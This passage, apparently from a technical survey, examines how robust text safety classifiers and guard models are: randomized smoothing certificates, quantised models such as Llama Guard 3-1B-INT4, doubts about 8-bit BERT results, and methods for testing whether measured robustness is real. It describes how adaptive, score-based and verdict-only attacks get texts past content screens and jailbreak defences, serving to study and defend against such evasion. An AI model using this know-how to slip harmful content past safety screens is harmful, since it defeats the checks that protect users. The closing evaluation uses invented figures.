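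The method uses only the labels *f* gives the copies, and the calculation involves no attack. It therefore works whether *f* is a neural network, a forest or a classifier with binned features, even if its gradient is zero. However, the guarantee applies only to *g*, and *f* on its own may be as fragile as before.

The size of the guarantee depends on how one-sided the vote is. Suppose a share *p* of the noisy copies are flagged, where *p* is above one half. Moving the input shifts the whole cloud of copies, and some of them may enter regions where *f* gives the other label. In the worst case, those regions all lie beyond a flat boundary that faces the direction of movement. If a share *p* of the cloud is on the near side, the boundary is *σ*Φ⁻¹(*p*) from the centre, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The majority cannot change until the centre reaches the boundary.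 Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the verdict is therefore constant within a Euclidean distance of

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

With *σ* = 0.25, *R* is 0.32 when *p* is 0.9 and 0.58 when *p* is 0.99. A larger *σ* increases *R* if *p* stays the same, but the added noise makes the copies harder to classify, which lowers *p* and can lower accuracy on unaltered texts.

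In practice nobody knows *p* exactly, so the developer estimates it from a sample and uses a cautious lower limit. Even if all *n* copies get the same label, the limit at 99.9% confidence is only 0.001^(1/*n*). This is the largest radius that a given number of copies can certify:

| Copies, all with the same label | Lower limit on *p* | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.501 | 0.003*σ* |
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50*σ* |
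| 1,000 | 0.993 | 2.46*σ* |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 3.81*σ* |

Ten copies certify almost nothing at this confidence level. Going from 100 to 1,000 copies takes ten times as much computation but increases the radius by less than two thirds.

A Euclidean radius can also be small compared with the distance an attacker can move an input. Changing each of 768 coordinates by 0.05 moves an embedding a distance of 1.39. Andriushchenko and Hein left smoothing out of their comparison for a related reason, because it competes with other methods only when the attacker is limited to very small changes in each number.

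### Smoothing over words

Adding Gaussian noise to an embedding still leaves the problem of relating distances between embeddings to changes in the text. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) instead adds noise to the words, by replacing each one with a random choice from a list of its synonyms. It classifies many such copies of the text and takes the majority label.

The certificate follows from how much the lists overlap. Suppose "charming" and "lovely" each have a list of 20 words and share 19 of them. The copies of a review that contains "charming" then have the same distribution as the copies of a review with "lovely" in its place, except for 5% of the cases. If the attacker replaces several words and *qᵢ* is the overlap for the *i*-th, the share of votes can change by at most

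$$1-\prod_i q_i$$

With three replacements and an overlap of 0.95 for each, the change is at most about 0.14, so the verdict is safe if more than 64% of the copies agree with it. If each overlap is only 0.8, the change can be as large as 0.49, and almost 99% of the copies must agree.

If two synonyms have the same list, the overlap is 1 and swapping them has no effect on the vote, which is the same protection a shared code gives. Unlike Synonym Encoding, SAFER can also certify swaps between words whose lists overlap only partly. Because SAFER treats the classifier as a black box, it works with BERT, for which interval bounds are too loose. But it certifies only replacements from its synonym table.

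*Text-CRS*, by Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023), covers more kinds of edit. It treats synonym replacement, reordering, insertion and deletion as combinations of moving words and changing their embeddings, and uses a suitable type of noise for each operation. The guarantee therefore has a separate limit for each operation. A free paraphrase may use all four many times and can easily exceed those limits.

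### Noise before rounding

Smoothing can also remove the abrupt changes at bin boundaries that make binned classifiers fragile. In *Defending against Whitebox Adversarial Attacks via Randomized Discretization*, Zhang and Liang (2019) add Gaussian noise to each pixel of an image, replace the pixel with the nearest of a few colours, and pass the result to an ordinary classifier.

The binned sport classifier from earlier, whose boundary is at *x* = 0.6, flags a text at 0.612 and passes one at 0.592. With noise of standard deviation 0.1 added before binning, it flags 54.8% of copies of the first text and 46.8% of copies of the second. The edit still flips the majority, but it changes the vote share by only 8 percentage points. Because the vote share changes smoothly with *x*, an attacker can recover a useful slope by averaging many copies, but Zhang and Liang's guarantee does not depend on hiding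 that slope.

Their guarantee limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how easily the noisy, rounded copies of the original image can be told from those of the altered one. If the two sets are nearly indistinguishable, no classifier can treat them very differently. Rounding never increases the divergence and can greatly reduce it. If the attacker changes a pixel from 0.90 to 0.88, again with noise of 0.1, the divergence is 0.02 before rounding. After rounding to black or white at 0.5, it is about 0.00001, because almost every copy of either pixel becomes white.

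A pixel near 0.5 keeps most of its divergence, so the method, like pixel codebooks, depends on having few pixels near an edge. Zhang and Liang reported that their defence was more robust than adversarially trained networks under a PGD attack on ImageNet photographs. This result measures accuracy under attack on images, not text, and is separate from the guarantee.

### The cost of checking every output

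A screen must classify every response, so evaluating each one repeatedly soon requires a lot of computation. Zizzo and colleagues measured a BERT classifier processing 143 prompts a second on one graphics processor. At that rate, a service with a million responses a day would keep the processor busy for about 8% of the time. Smoothing with 1,000 copies of each response would require 81 processors working all day, and classifying each response would take about seven seconds of processing.

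SmoothLLM, a jailbreak defence based on the same idea, gives some indication of how well a version that needs less computation can work. In tests by Goren and colleagues, it made ten copies of each prompt, altered 10% of each copy at random and rejected the prompt if the language model refused most of them. On Qwen2.5-0.5B it took 11 times as long as the undefended model, but MalwareGen prompts still succeeded 77% of the time, compared with 91% without it. Zizzo and colleagues describe it as a defence against one style of jailbreak, which uses an optimised string that stops working if a few characters change. A harmful request in ordinary language can still work after such changes.

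SmoothLLM also flagged about 15% of the harmless prompts in the benchmark, judging by its precision and recall, while the word-based forest flagged less than 0.1%. The forest took 0.014 seconds per prompt on an ordinary processor, and SmoothLLM took 18 seconds on a graphics processor. SmoothLLM is slower partly because it generates full responses, which a smoothed classifier would not need to do.

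Forests on activations take little extra compute because the language model has already computed their inputs. AlignTree added about 3% to the running time of Gemma-3-12B on harmless everyday questions. The bound of Andriushchenko and Hein would also take little compute, since 50 trees with six levels have at most 3,200 leaves to check, but it would only certify small changes to the 48 or so features. To certify changes to the text by smoothing, the operator would have to run the language model again on every noisy copy, which would remove the advantage of using its activations.

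The operator would also need a certificate for each text as it arrives, because a high certified accuracy on a test set does not cover new texts. If a smoothed screen passes a response with certified radius *R*, it would also pass every text within *R* of it. So if an attacker made the response by editing a text within that distance, the screen would have passed the original too. The response may still be harmful, because the screen may have failed to recognise the original as harmful.

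## Low-precision weights in text classifiers

Developers often store a screen's weights in fewer bits so that it can check every response with less computation or run on a phone. Quantisation replaces each weight, which normally takes up 32 or 16 bits, with an 8-bit or 4-bit integer. This can make a model up to eight times smaller. Two studies report that 8-bit text classifiers are much harder to fool than the originals. There is no obvious explanation for this, since rounding the weights does not by itself create plateaus.

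### Scale and zero point

An integer *q* stands for the real number

$$r=S(q-Z),\qquad S=\frac{d_{\max}-d_{\min}}{q_{\max}-q_{\min}}$$

The scale *S* is the range of the weights divided by the range of the integers, and the zero point *Z* is the integer that stands for 0.

Suppose a classifier has the weights −0.60, 0.04, 0.27 and 0.90, which span a range of 1.5. Four bits can hold the integers from 0 to 15, so the scale *S* is 1.5/15 = 0.1 and the zero point *Z* is 6. To store 0.27, the developer divides it by 0.1, adds 6 to get 8.7, and rounds to 9. The classifier later converts this back to 0.1 × (9 − 6) = 0.3. Eight bits can hold the integers from 0 to 255, so *S* is about 0.0059 and *Z* is 102.

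| Original weight | 8-bit integer | Value it stands for | 4-bit integer | Value it stands for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.60 | 0 | −0.600 | 0 | −0.6 |
| 0.04 | 109 | 0.041 | 6 | 0.0 |
| 0.27 | 148 | 0.271 | 9 | 0.3 |
| 0.90 | 255 | 0.900 | 15 | 0.9 |

A text with features 2, 0.5, 2 and 0.7 has a weighted sum of −0.010 with the original weights, −0.008 with 8-bit weights and 0.030 with 4-bit weights. If this classifier flags a text about sport when the sum is at least zero, only the 4-bit version flags this text. In the 4-bit version, the second feature also has no effect because its weight has become zero.

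Post-training quantisation rounds the weights of a trained model. Quantisation-aware training applies the rounding during training, so the weights can adjust to it. Developers can also round the activations. Dynamic quantisation calculates their scale and zero point separately for each input.

### A guard model in 440 megabytes

Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4*, describe how Meta compressed a guard model to run on phones. They started with Llama 3.2 1B, a small general-purpose language model, and combined rounding with other ways of shrinking it:

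| Step | Size afterwards |
|---|---|
| Original model with 16-bit weights | 2.8 GB |
| Remove 4 of the 16 layers and narrow the others | 2.1 GB |
| Store the weights of the linear layers in 4 bits | 0.9 GB |
| Store the embedding table in 4 bits | 0.5 GB |
| Cut the output layer from 128,000 tokens to 20 | 0.4 GB |

The last step works because a guard model needs only a few output tokens, such as "safe", "unsafe" and the harm category numbers. For the linear layers, Fedorov and colleagues used quantisation-aware training with a separate scale for each group of 256 weights, so one large weight widens the quantisation steps only within its own group. They also used distillation, training the model to imitate the outputs of a Llama Guard model with 8 billion parameters, which raised F1 by 1.3 percentage points.

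On Meta's internal test set, the compressed model did slightly better in English than the uncompressed model of the same generation, but not as well as the much larger one:

| Model | Size | F1, English | False-positive rate, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3-8B | 14.9 GB | 0.939 | 4.0% |
| Llama Guard 3-1B | 2.8 GB | 0.899 | 9.0% |
| Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4 | 0.4 GB | 0.904 | 8.4% |

The compressed model's lead over Llama Guard 3-1B is smaller than the gain from distillation, so compression probably reduced accuracy. Results in other languages were also less favourable. Fedorov and colleagues write that the compressed model matched or beat Llama Guard 3-1B on F1 in five of eight non-English languages, but their table shows it doing so in only four. The false-positive rate rose from 1.2% to 7.2% in French and from 6.0% to 13.5% in German.

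Fedorov and colleagues report no attacks on the model but warn that adversarial prompts may bypass it. The model has rounded weights and also rounds the inputs to its linear layers to 8 bits, so its activations change in steps. But the scale for each token depends on that token's largest and smallest activations. A tiny change in either can shift all the token's rounded values, so the score may still vary between steps.

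A small classifier can also screen prompts before they reach a compressed language model. In *LiteLMGuard*, Nakka, Dani and colleagues (2025) used ELECTRA, a text model similar to BERT, to do this on phones in about 135 milliseconds. Three of the seven quantised language models they tested gave unsafe answers to more than 80% of plainly harmful requests. They compared each model with and without the screen but not with its unquantised version, so rounding may not have caused the unsafe answers.

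### Large gains on 8-bit BERT

The largest claims for text classifiers come from Neshaei, Boreshban and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Quantization on the Robustness of Transformer-based Text Classifiers*. After training, they applied dynamic 8-bit quantisation to BERT and DistilBERT, a smaller model trained to imitate BERT. This shrank BERT from 418 MB to 173 MB, and its clean accuracy on SST-2 fell only from 94.12% to 93.52%.

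They attacked the classifiers with TextFooler, PWWS and particle-swarm search, using 1,000 test samples. The datasets were SST-2 and Emotion, a set of tweets labelled by the feeling they express. The table shows accuracy on the altered texts, first for the original model and then for the quantised one.

| Model and dataset | TextFooler | Particle swarm | PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SST-2 | 5.99% → 27.00% | 6.96% → 16.04% | 12.00% → 55.70% |
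| DistilBERT, SST-2 | 3.69% → 26.95% | 6.96% → 16.54% | 14.20% → 45.50% |
| BERT, Emotion | 2.00% → 19.90% | 7.78% → 13.53% | 6.90% → 29.30% |
| DistilBERT, Emotion | 1.51% → 15.71% | 5.66% → 9.74% | 5.40% → 27.30% |

The average gain was 18.68 percentage points, which is too large to be due to chance with 1,000 samples. Neshaei and colleagues attribute the gains to lower precision, which they think makes a model less sensitive to changes in its input.

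They also compared quantisation with adversarial training, in which they added TextFooler's altered texts to the training data. On Emotion, adversarial training raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler from 2.00% to 5.25%, compared with 19.90% for quantisation. On the MR film-review sentences, it raised accuracy from 5.25% to 18.70%, compared with 41.65% for quantisation.

### Which model did the attacks query?

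Neshaei and colleagues write that they generated the adversarial examples and then tested both the quantised and the original models on them. They do not say which model the attacks queried, but it was probably the original, because its accuracy is so low. Their published examples are consistent with this. In one, the attack changes "refreshingly novel ride" to "refreshfully novel twit", and the same altered sentence fools the original BERT but not the quantised one. Separate attacks on the two models would normally have produced two different altered sentences.

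The 27.00% therefore seems to come from a transfer test, which reuses adversarial examples made against a different model. Such a test can show a gain even if the model being tested is just as easy to fool. TextFooler stops as soon as the predicted label changes, so many of its examples are only just across the original model's decision boundary. Rounding the weights moves the boundary slightly, which puts some of those examples back on the correct side.

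This can happen with the four-weight classifier. Suppose a text has features 1.8, 0.5, 2 and 0.7. Its weighted sum is 0.110 with the original weights and 0.150 with the 4-bit weights, so both versions flag it. An attacker querying the original swaps a word, which raises the first feature to 2. The original's sum falls to −0.010, so the text passes and the attack stops. The 4-bit sum is still 0.030, so this text would count as a success for quantisation in a transfer test. An attacker querying the 4-bit classifier would see that the text was still flagged and keep going, and would only need to raise the first feature by just over 0.05 more to evade it.

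The comparison also favours whichever model the attacker did not query. The attack selected altered texts that the original model gets wrong, so another model of similar accuracy will probably do better on them. If Neshaei and colleagues had attacked the quantised BERT and tested the original on the results, the original might have looked more robust. Even as a transfer result, an accuracy of 27.00% shows poor protection, since the quantised BERT mislabelled 73% of the altered sentences.

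Results for image classifiers also depend on how testers choose the examples. To test transfer between full-precision and quantised networks, Bernhard and colleagues used attacks that push an image well past the decision boundary, because such images are more likely to fool the second network. *David and Goliath* (2024) reports that the success of attacks transferred from 32-bit to 8-bit networks depended heavily on the combination of attack and model. On CIFAR-10, the gradients of the two versions were at right angles on average, so a direction that fooled one was a poor guide to fooling the other. *Breaking TinyML* (2026) cites earlier work in which quantisation made transferred attacks less effective.

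The adversarial-training results are puzzling whether or not the attack queried the adversarially trained BERT directly. If it did, the comparison favours quantisation, because the quantised model faced only examples transferred from the original model. If Neshaei and colleagues reused those transferred examples for the adversarially trained model too, 5.25% on Emotion is surprisingly low for a model trained on similar texts.

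A fairly simple experiment would settle the matter by running TextFooler separately against the original and the quantised BERT, with the same 1,000 texts, synonym rules and query limit, and then testing each model on the examples made against the other. If the quantised model's accuracy fell to about 6% under direct attack, the reported gain would be an effect of transfer. If it stayed near 27%, the model really would be harder for TextFooler to fool. The experiment should also include a second full-precision BERT, fine-tuned from a different random start. If this model also classified about 27% of the examples made against the original correctly, the gain would not be specific to rounding.

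### An earlier study with a similar result

In *Beyond Preserved Accuracy*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) ran TextFooler on 8-bit versions of BERT, using SST-2 and MNLI, a task about whether one sentence follows from another. Their work came before the study by Neshaei and colleagues, who believed that theirs was the first of its kind for language models.

| Version of BERT | MNLI, clean | MNLI, attacked | SST-2, clean | SST-2, attacked |
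|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.5% | 8.1% | 92.0% | 7.5% |
| 8-bit, rounded after training | 80.7% | 40.2% | 90.1% | 26.5% |
| 8-bit, rounded during training | 83.4% | 6.8% | 91.4% | 6.6% |
| 8-bit, rounded after training, then fine-tuned | 82.9% | 7.1% | Not reported | Not reported |

The 26.5% on SST-2 is close to the 27.00% that Neshaei and colleagues report. Xu and colleagues give a separate average number of queries for each model, which suggests they attacked each one directly. If so, a gain of this size can survive a direct attack, and transfer may not explain all of the later result.

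But the gain does not come from 8-bit precision alone. When Xu and colleagues rounded models during training, or fine-tuned them after rounding, the models were slightly easier to fool than the original. Distillation after rounding had a similar effect, with 7.5% accuracy under attack on MNLI. Xu and colleagues suggest that rounding acts as regularisation, which reduces overfitting, and that further training makes the model overfit again.

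A shift towards one label could also explain these results. Suppose half the reviews have a logit of 4, half have −4, and an attacker can move any logit by up to 5. The attacker can then flip every review, so accuracy under attack is zero. If rounding adds 2 to every logit, the logits become 6 and −2. Clean accuracy stays at 100%, but the attacker can no longer flip the positive reviews, so accuracy under attack rises to 50%. Further training could correct the shift and remove the gain. Results broken down by label would show whether this had happened, but Xu and colleagues report only totals.

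In a screening classifier, such a shift would have the same effect as changing the threshold, which the operator could do without rounding anything.

Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4 was trained with the rounding already applied. If the results for BERT also hold for this model, its low precision should not make it more robust.

### Results from generating models

Tests of quantised language models that generate text or code give mixed results, which are only indirect evidence about text classifiers.

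Fang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Smaller = Weaker?*, tested 12 code-writing models with between 350 million and 33 billion parameters. They altered the instructions by capitalising random letters, swapping in random synonyms, or translating the text into German and back. For each combination of model, dataset and alteration, they compared how much performance fell before and after quantisation. The quantised model lost less in 51.59% of cases and the original in 42.86%, with no difference in the remaining 5.56%. (The conclusion of the paper gives the first figure as 59.72%, which does not match the results.)

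The percentages correspond to 65 and 54 cases out of 126. A fair coin would give a split at least that uneven more than a third of the time, so the overall difference could easily be due to chance. Quantisation tended to help smaller models and hurt larger ones. None of the alterations targeted a particular model, so the comparison did not favour either version, unlike a transfer test. But testing with random changes also gives little information about how a model would perform against an attacker who searches for its mistakes.

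In *Jagged Robustness*, Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026) measured how often Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model, complied with unsafe requests. They compared the original 16-bit weights with three compressed versions. One version used AWQ, which takes the model's activations into account when rounding its weights.

| Version | Complied with unsafe requests |
|---|---|
| 16-bit | 14.67% |
| INT8 | 13.33% |
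| AWQ | 11.00% |
| INT4 | 19.00% |

INT4 raised compliance by 4.33 percentage points, but the other two versions lowered it. Each figure comes from 300 requests, so the increase is 13 responses. Treating the two sets of responses as independent samples gives a margin of error of about 6 points on the difference, so the increase could be due to chance. Agnihotri and colleagues acknowledge that they ran each test only once and calculated no confidence intervals. They also used another language model to judge the responses. Under INT4, compliance with deceptive requests rose from 42.67% to 53.67%, which is harder to attribute to chance.

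A guard model's task is closer to their multiple-choice tests, where the model only has to rank a fixed set of answers. INT4 lowered accuracy by 4.39 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and raised it by 0.39 points on TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy. Neither kind of test involved altered inputs, so these results show how rounding affects a model's ordinary behaviour but not its resistance to attack.

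### How errors grow through the layers

Rounding can also make a classifier easier to fool. Lin and colleagues showed this for image networks with rounded activations and proposed a remedy called Defensive Quantization.

Rounding removes the difference between an original activation and its altered version if both round to the same value, but it can enlarge the difference if they do not. For example, rounding to the nearest 0.1 turns activations of 0.62 and 0.68 into 0.6 and 0.7, which increases the difference from 0.06 to 0.1. Lin and colleagues found that 3-bit rounding after the first layer of a network reduced the difference when the attacker could change each pixel by up to about 3 on a scale of 0 to 255, and increased it for larger changes.

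Later layers make this worse because they tend to stretch differences. The most that a layer can stretch any difference is called its Lipschitz constant. For a network *f* with layers *φ*₁ to *φ*_L, the constants multiply:

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\le\prod_{i=1}^{L}\mathrm{Lip}(\phi_i)$$

If each of 12 layers multiplies a difference by 1.5, the difference ends up about 130 times as large. A change that rounding would have removed in the first layer can therefore cross several bins in a later one.

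*A Layer-wise Adversarial-aware Quantization Optimization for Improving Robustness* (2021) describes how rounding the weights adds a new error at each layer, which the following layers amplify. If each of 12 layers adds an error of 0.01 and multiplies earlier errors by 1.5, the total can reach 2.57, compared with at most 0.12 without amplification. Unlike an attacker's changes, these errors also affect unaltered texts. They can move the decision boundary even when every weight is almost correct, which would help to explain why models with 8-bit weights can correctly classify so many transferred adversarial examples.

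Defensive Quantization tries to prevent the stretching by adding a penalty to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}+\frac{\beta}{2}\sum_{l}\lVert W_l^{\top}W_l-I\rVert^2$$

The first term is the ordinary classification loss, *W*ₗ is the weight matrix of layer *l*, and *β* sets the strength of the penalty. If *W*ₗᵀ*W*ₗ equals the identity matrix *I*, the layer leaves the length of every difference unchanged. These are the results on CIFAR-10 for changes of up to 8, using the one-step FGSM attack:

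| Training | Measure | Full precision | 5-bit | 4-bit | 1-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Clean accuracy | 94.8% | 94.7% | 93.9% | 42.0% |
| Ordinary | Accuracy under FGSM | 39.3% | 30.2% | 19.0% | 9.0% |
| With the penalty | Clean accuracy | 95.9% | 95.8% | 95.8% | 95.8% |
| With the penalty | Accuracy under FGSM | 49.1% | 51.8% | 49.8% | 51.3% |

With ordinary training, 5-bit rounding hardly affected clean accuracy but lowered accuracy under attack by 9 points. With the penalty, rounding no longer caused this drop. Most of the improvement came from the penalty, which raised the full-precision network's accuracy under attack by 9.8 points, and rounding added at most another 2.7.

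FGSM is a weak attack, and the gain was much smaller under PGD, where accuracy rose only from 1% to 4% for changes of the same size. Defensive Quantization lowered accuracy from 64% to 50% on images made with PGD against another network, although Lin and colleagues write that it consistently improved robustness to such attacks. It worked better combined with adversarial training, raising accuracy under direct PGD from 43% to 50% and also helping against transferred images.

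Rounding may protect less against word swaps than against small pixel changes. *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (2025) reports that 2-bit and 4-bit image networks resisted small pixel changes better than the full-precision network, but gained little against patches, which replace part of the image. A word swap is more like a patch, because it replaces a whole embedding. Transformers also rescale their vectors at every layer, so errors may grow at a different rate in BERT or a guard model than in the image networks of Lin and colleagues.

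## How to test whether measured robustness is real

An attack can fail because no allowed change fools the classifier, or because the search missed a change that would. Developers often mistake the second case for the first. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined thirteen defences, mostly for image classifiers, from leading machine learning conferences. Nearly all the developers had already tried adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. Even so, new attacks using only known techniques reduced the accuracy of every defence to well below the claimed level.

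EMPIR, one of the thirteen, relies on low precision. It takes a majority vote of three networks, two of which use 2-bit activations and 2-bit or 4-bit weights. Its developers reported 13.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for pixel changes of up to 0.1, using an attack that already approximated the gradient through the rounding. Tramèr and colleagues instead averaged the three networks' probabilities and ran PGD on the average for 100 steps rather than 40. Accuracy fell to 1.5%, even though pixel changes were limited to 0.031. A good test therefore requires more than repairing the gradient. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (Serban, 2020) cites a similar finding for binarised networks, whose occasional advantage over full-precision ones was only apparent.

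### Fixing the rules

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) advises developers to begin by stating what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Without those limits, nobody can test a claim of robustness fairly. For a topic classifier, developers might state that the attacker knows everything about the model and may replace up to three words, each with one of five listed synonyms.

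The tester then uses a separate sample of harmless texts to choose the decision threshold, for example one that flags 5% of them. To compare a binned classifier with an unbinned one, the tester needs to give both the same false-positive rate, because a classifier that flags more texts is harder to evade. The binned classifier's coarse scores may allow only certain rates, such as 3% or 8%, in which case the tester can pick one of those and set the unbinned classifier's threshold to match.

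Athalye and colleagues add that an adaptive attack is designed after the defence has been completely specified. If the developers move the bin edges in response to an attack, the old result no longer counts, and the new version needs a new attack.

### Counting zero gradients and ties

Computing the gradient on a few texts shows whether a gradient attack is worth running. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) make this the first of six automatic checks, which they tested mainly on image classifiers. They compute the gradient for ten inputs and, if any gradient is zero or missing, fix the problem before continuing.

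Their second check looks for a loss that is too noisy to follow. It measures the loss *L*₀ at the input and the losses *L*₁ to *L*ₛ at 100 random points very close by, then computes

$$V(x)=\min\!\left(\frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s}\left|\frac{L_0-L_i}{L_0}\right|,\,1\right)$$

The check fails if *V* is at least 0.1. On a plateau every *L*ᵢ equals *L*₀, so *V* is zero. A binned classifier therefore passes this check, and only the zero-gradient check detects the plateau.

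For text, it also helps to count how many one-word swaps leave the score exactly the same. The tester submits every version with one word swapped and compares the scores before any rounding for display. If 95 of 100 swaps leave the score unchanged, a search that changes one word at a time has only five useful results.

*Measuring the False Sense of Security* argues that masking should be measured numerically, because a checklist reveals little about the loss and makes models hard to compare. For a binned classifier, two simple measures are the share of zero gradients and the share of tied swaps. They show how hard the classifier is to search, but not how many evading texts exist. For example, a classifier that flagged every text would score 100% on both measures, even though no text could evade it.

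### Attacking in several ways

The next step is a gradient attack on the whole classifier, using one of the repairs described earlier, such as a straight-through estimator. Pintor and colleagues re-examined a defence that compresses images as JPEG files. Its developers had attacked the network without the compression, and accuracy on the resulting images was 74%. It fell to 1% when Pintor and colleagues included an approximation of the compression and used an attack that aims for confident mistakes.

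A faulty repair to an attack can make any classifier look robust, so Carlini and colleagues recommend trying new attacks on models known to be weak, including some built to be weak. An easy way to build one is to add Goodfellow's fine staircase function to an ordinary classifier, which hides the gradient but leaves the weaknesses in place. If the ordinary attack succeeds without the staircase but the repaired attack fails with it, the repair is at fault.

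The next step requires both score-based and verdict-only searches, using the same synonym rules as the gradient attack. Carlini and colleagues point out that thresholding a model's outputs can stop attacks that rely on scores, while a defence has fewer ways to block a verdict-only attack by accident. A transfer test can add a few successes, but Tramèr and colleagues estimate that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so such attacks can rarely disprove a claim of 50% accuracy or less.

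The tester then gives each attack more steps, queries and starting points. Tramèr and colleagues show how much this can matter, using an ensemble of image classifiers that its developers had tested with only ten steps of PGD. The attacks below all allowed the same pixel changes.

| Attack on the ensemble | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| PGD as the developers ran it | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
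| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| 250 steps, three attempts per image | 7% |
| A different attack added | 5% |
| That attack repeated on the remaining images | 0% |

Different attacks usually fool the classifier on different texts, so the tester should count a text as correct only if it survives all of them. For a set of attacks *A* and *n* texts, this gives a figure at least as low as that of the best single attack:

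$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{a\in A}\mathbf 1[f(a(x_i))=y_i]\;\le\;\min_{a\in A}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1[f(a(x_i))=y_i]$$

An attack should count as successful if any point it reaches fools the classifier. Pintor and colleagues found that four popular software libraries returned the last point that PGD reached, even if an earlier point had fooled the classifier. This error could make a binned classifier look more robust than it is, because its score can jump across the threshold at one step and back at the next.

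If the rules allow few enough versions of each text, or an encoder maps those versions to few enough codes, the tester can check every case and get an exact result for those texts.

### Warning signs

A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can and also has the gradient. If a black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box attack, the white-box attack is using the gradient badly or the gradient is useless. Carlini and colleagues suggest looking at the individual examples that only the black-box attack succeeded on, because averages can hide them.

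When a black-box attack beats a gradient attack, this is a less reliable sign of gradient masking for text than for images. In tests by Lei and colleagues, search using only the model's scores beat the first-order gradient estimate even on classifiers without bins. A tester should therefore run the same two attacks on an unbinned version of the classifier. If the black-box attack does better only on the binned version, masking is the likely cause.

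**Random sampling beats optimisation.** Random guesses use no information about the classifier, so an optimised attack that does worse is being misled by the information it uses. Tramèr and colleagues found this when attacking a complicated classifier of handwritten digits. Giving PGD more steps had little effect, but trying a few thousand random changes to each image brought accuracy below 50%. This showed that the optimised attack was poor, but not why. The cause was randomness in the classifier, which mislabelled even unaltered images 5% to 10% of the time.

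Failing to find an attack by random sampling is weak evidence of robustness. If one in a billion allowed changes fools the classifier, a million random tries have only a 0.1% chance of finding one.

**More steps do not help.** An attack's success rate should rise over the first steps and then level off. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) lists the expectation that more steps should raise the success rate, which applies to the early stage. Carlini and colleagues tell testers to check that doubling the number of steps does not raise it, to confirm that the attack has converged. If 100 steps do no better than one, the attack may never have started to make progress.

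A plateau produces this pattern and can also confuse an automatic test of convergence. Pintor and colleagues record the lowest loss found so far, *L̂*, where a lower loss is better for the attacker. They then compare its fall over the last *k* of *n* steps with its fall over the whole attack:

$$D(x)=\frac{\hat L_{n-k}-\hat L_{n}}{\hat L_{0}-\hat L_{n}}$$

The subscripts count steps from the start of the attack. With *k* = 10, they treat the attack as unfinished if *D* is at least 1%. If the loss never changes, *D* is zero divided by zero. A program that replaces this with zero will report that the attack has converged, although the attack has achieved nothing.

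**Measured robustness is suspect if an attack allowed unlimited changes sometimes fails.** An attacker who may replace every word can turn a match report into a recipe, which a sport classifier should not label as sport. If the attack still fails, it must be getting stuck, because texts that evade the classifier exist. Similarly, one image defence examined by Tramèr and colleagues kept nearly 40% accuracy when the attacker could change each pixel by 0.5, which is enough to turn any image a uniform grey. Its developers took the fall in accuracy as evidence against gradient masking. Tramèr and colleagues found a numerically unstable calculation, removed it, and cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 from a reported 57% to under 5% for changes of 0.031.

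Pintor and colleagues ran unlimited attacks on six published, reputedly robust image classifiers. For each classifier, the attacks failed on at least two of the ten images tested, so Pintor and colleagues call the earlier evaluations unreliable. That may be too strong, because the failures prove that the attacks can get stuck, but not that a better attack would do much more damage within the original limits.

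Carlini and colleagues warn that passing every item on their checklist is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good evaluation. None of these signs will reveal a fault that nobody has thought to look for.

### An invented evaluation of a binned classifier

This example uses invented figures. A classifier that bins all its features is meant to flag texts about sport. The tester has 200 such texts, each 20 words long, and has set the threshold so that the classifier flags 5% of other texts. An attacker may replace up to three words, each with one of five synonyms, which gives 147,350 altered versions of each text.

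The gradient is zero on all 200 texts. Of the 100 possible single swaps in each text, an average of 93 leave the score unchanged.

| Test (invented figures) | Correct under this test | Correct under every test so far |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 94% | 94% |
| Gradient-guided attack, exact gradient | 90% | 90% |
| 500 random versions of each text | 73% | 72% |
| Gradient-guided attack, straight-through estimator | 59% | 56% |
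| Score-based search | 62% | 52% |
| Verdict-only search | 53% | 45% |
| Straight-through and verdict-only attacks, ten times the queries | 44% | 41% |
| Every allowed version | 38% | 38% |

The classifier's 90% accuracy under the first gradient attack shows only that its robust accuracy is at most 90%. The gradient was zero everywhere, so the attack tried only a few arbitrary swaps. Even with unlimited swaps, the same attack leaves 65% of the texts flagged, which confirms that it is getting stuck.

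Random versions then fool the classifier on far more texts. This shows that the gradient attack was failing, and lowers the upper limit on robust accuracy to 72%. Using the straight-through estimator lowers that limit further, to 56%, so the repaired gradient contains useful information.

The score-based search does slightly worse than the repaired gradient attack, as expected with so many ties. A tester who ran only this search would have reported 62%. But the search also finds evading versions of eight texts that every earlier test missed, which lowers the combined figure from 56% to 52%.

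The tester should be worried that the verdict-only search does better than the repaired gradient attack with much less information. The repair may ignore how close each feature is to a bin edge, so a soft quantiser is worth trying. Giving both attacks more queries lowers the combined robust accuracy again, so at least one had not converged. The tester now knows that robust accuracy is at most 41%, but not how much lower it is.

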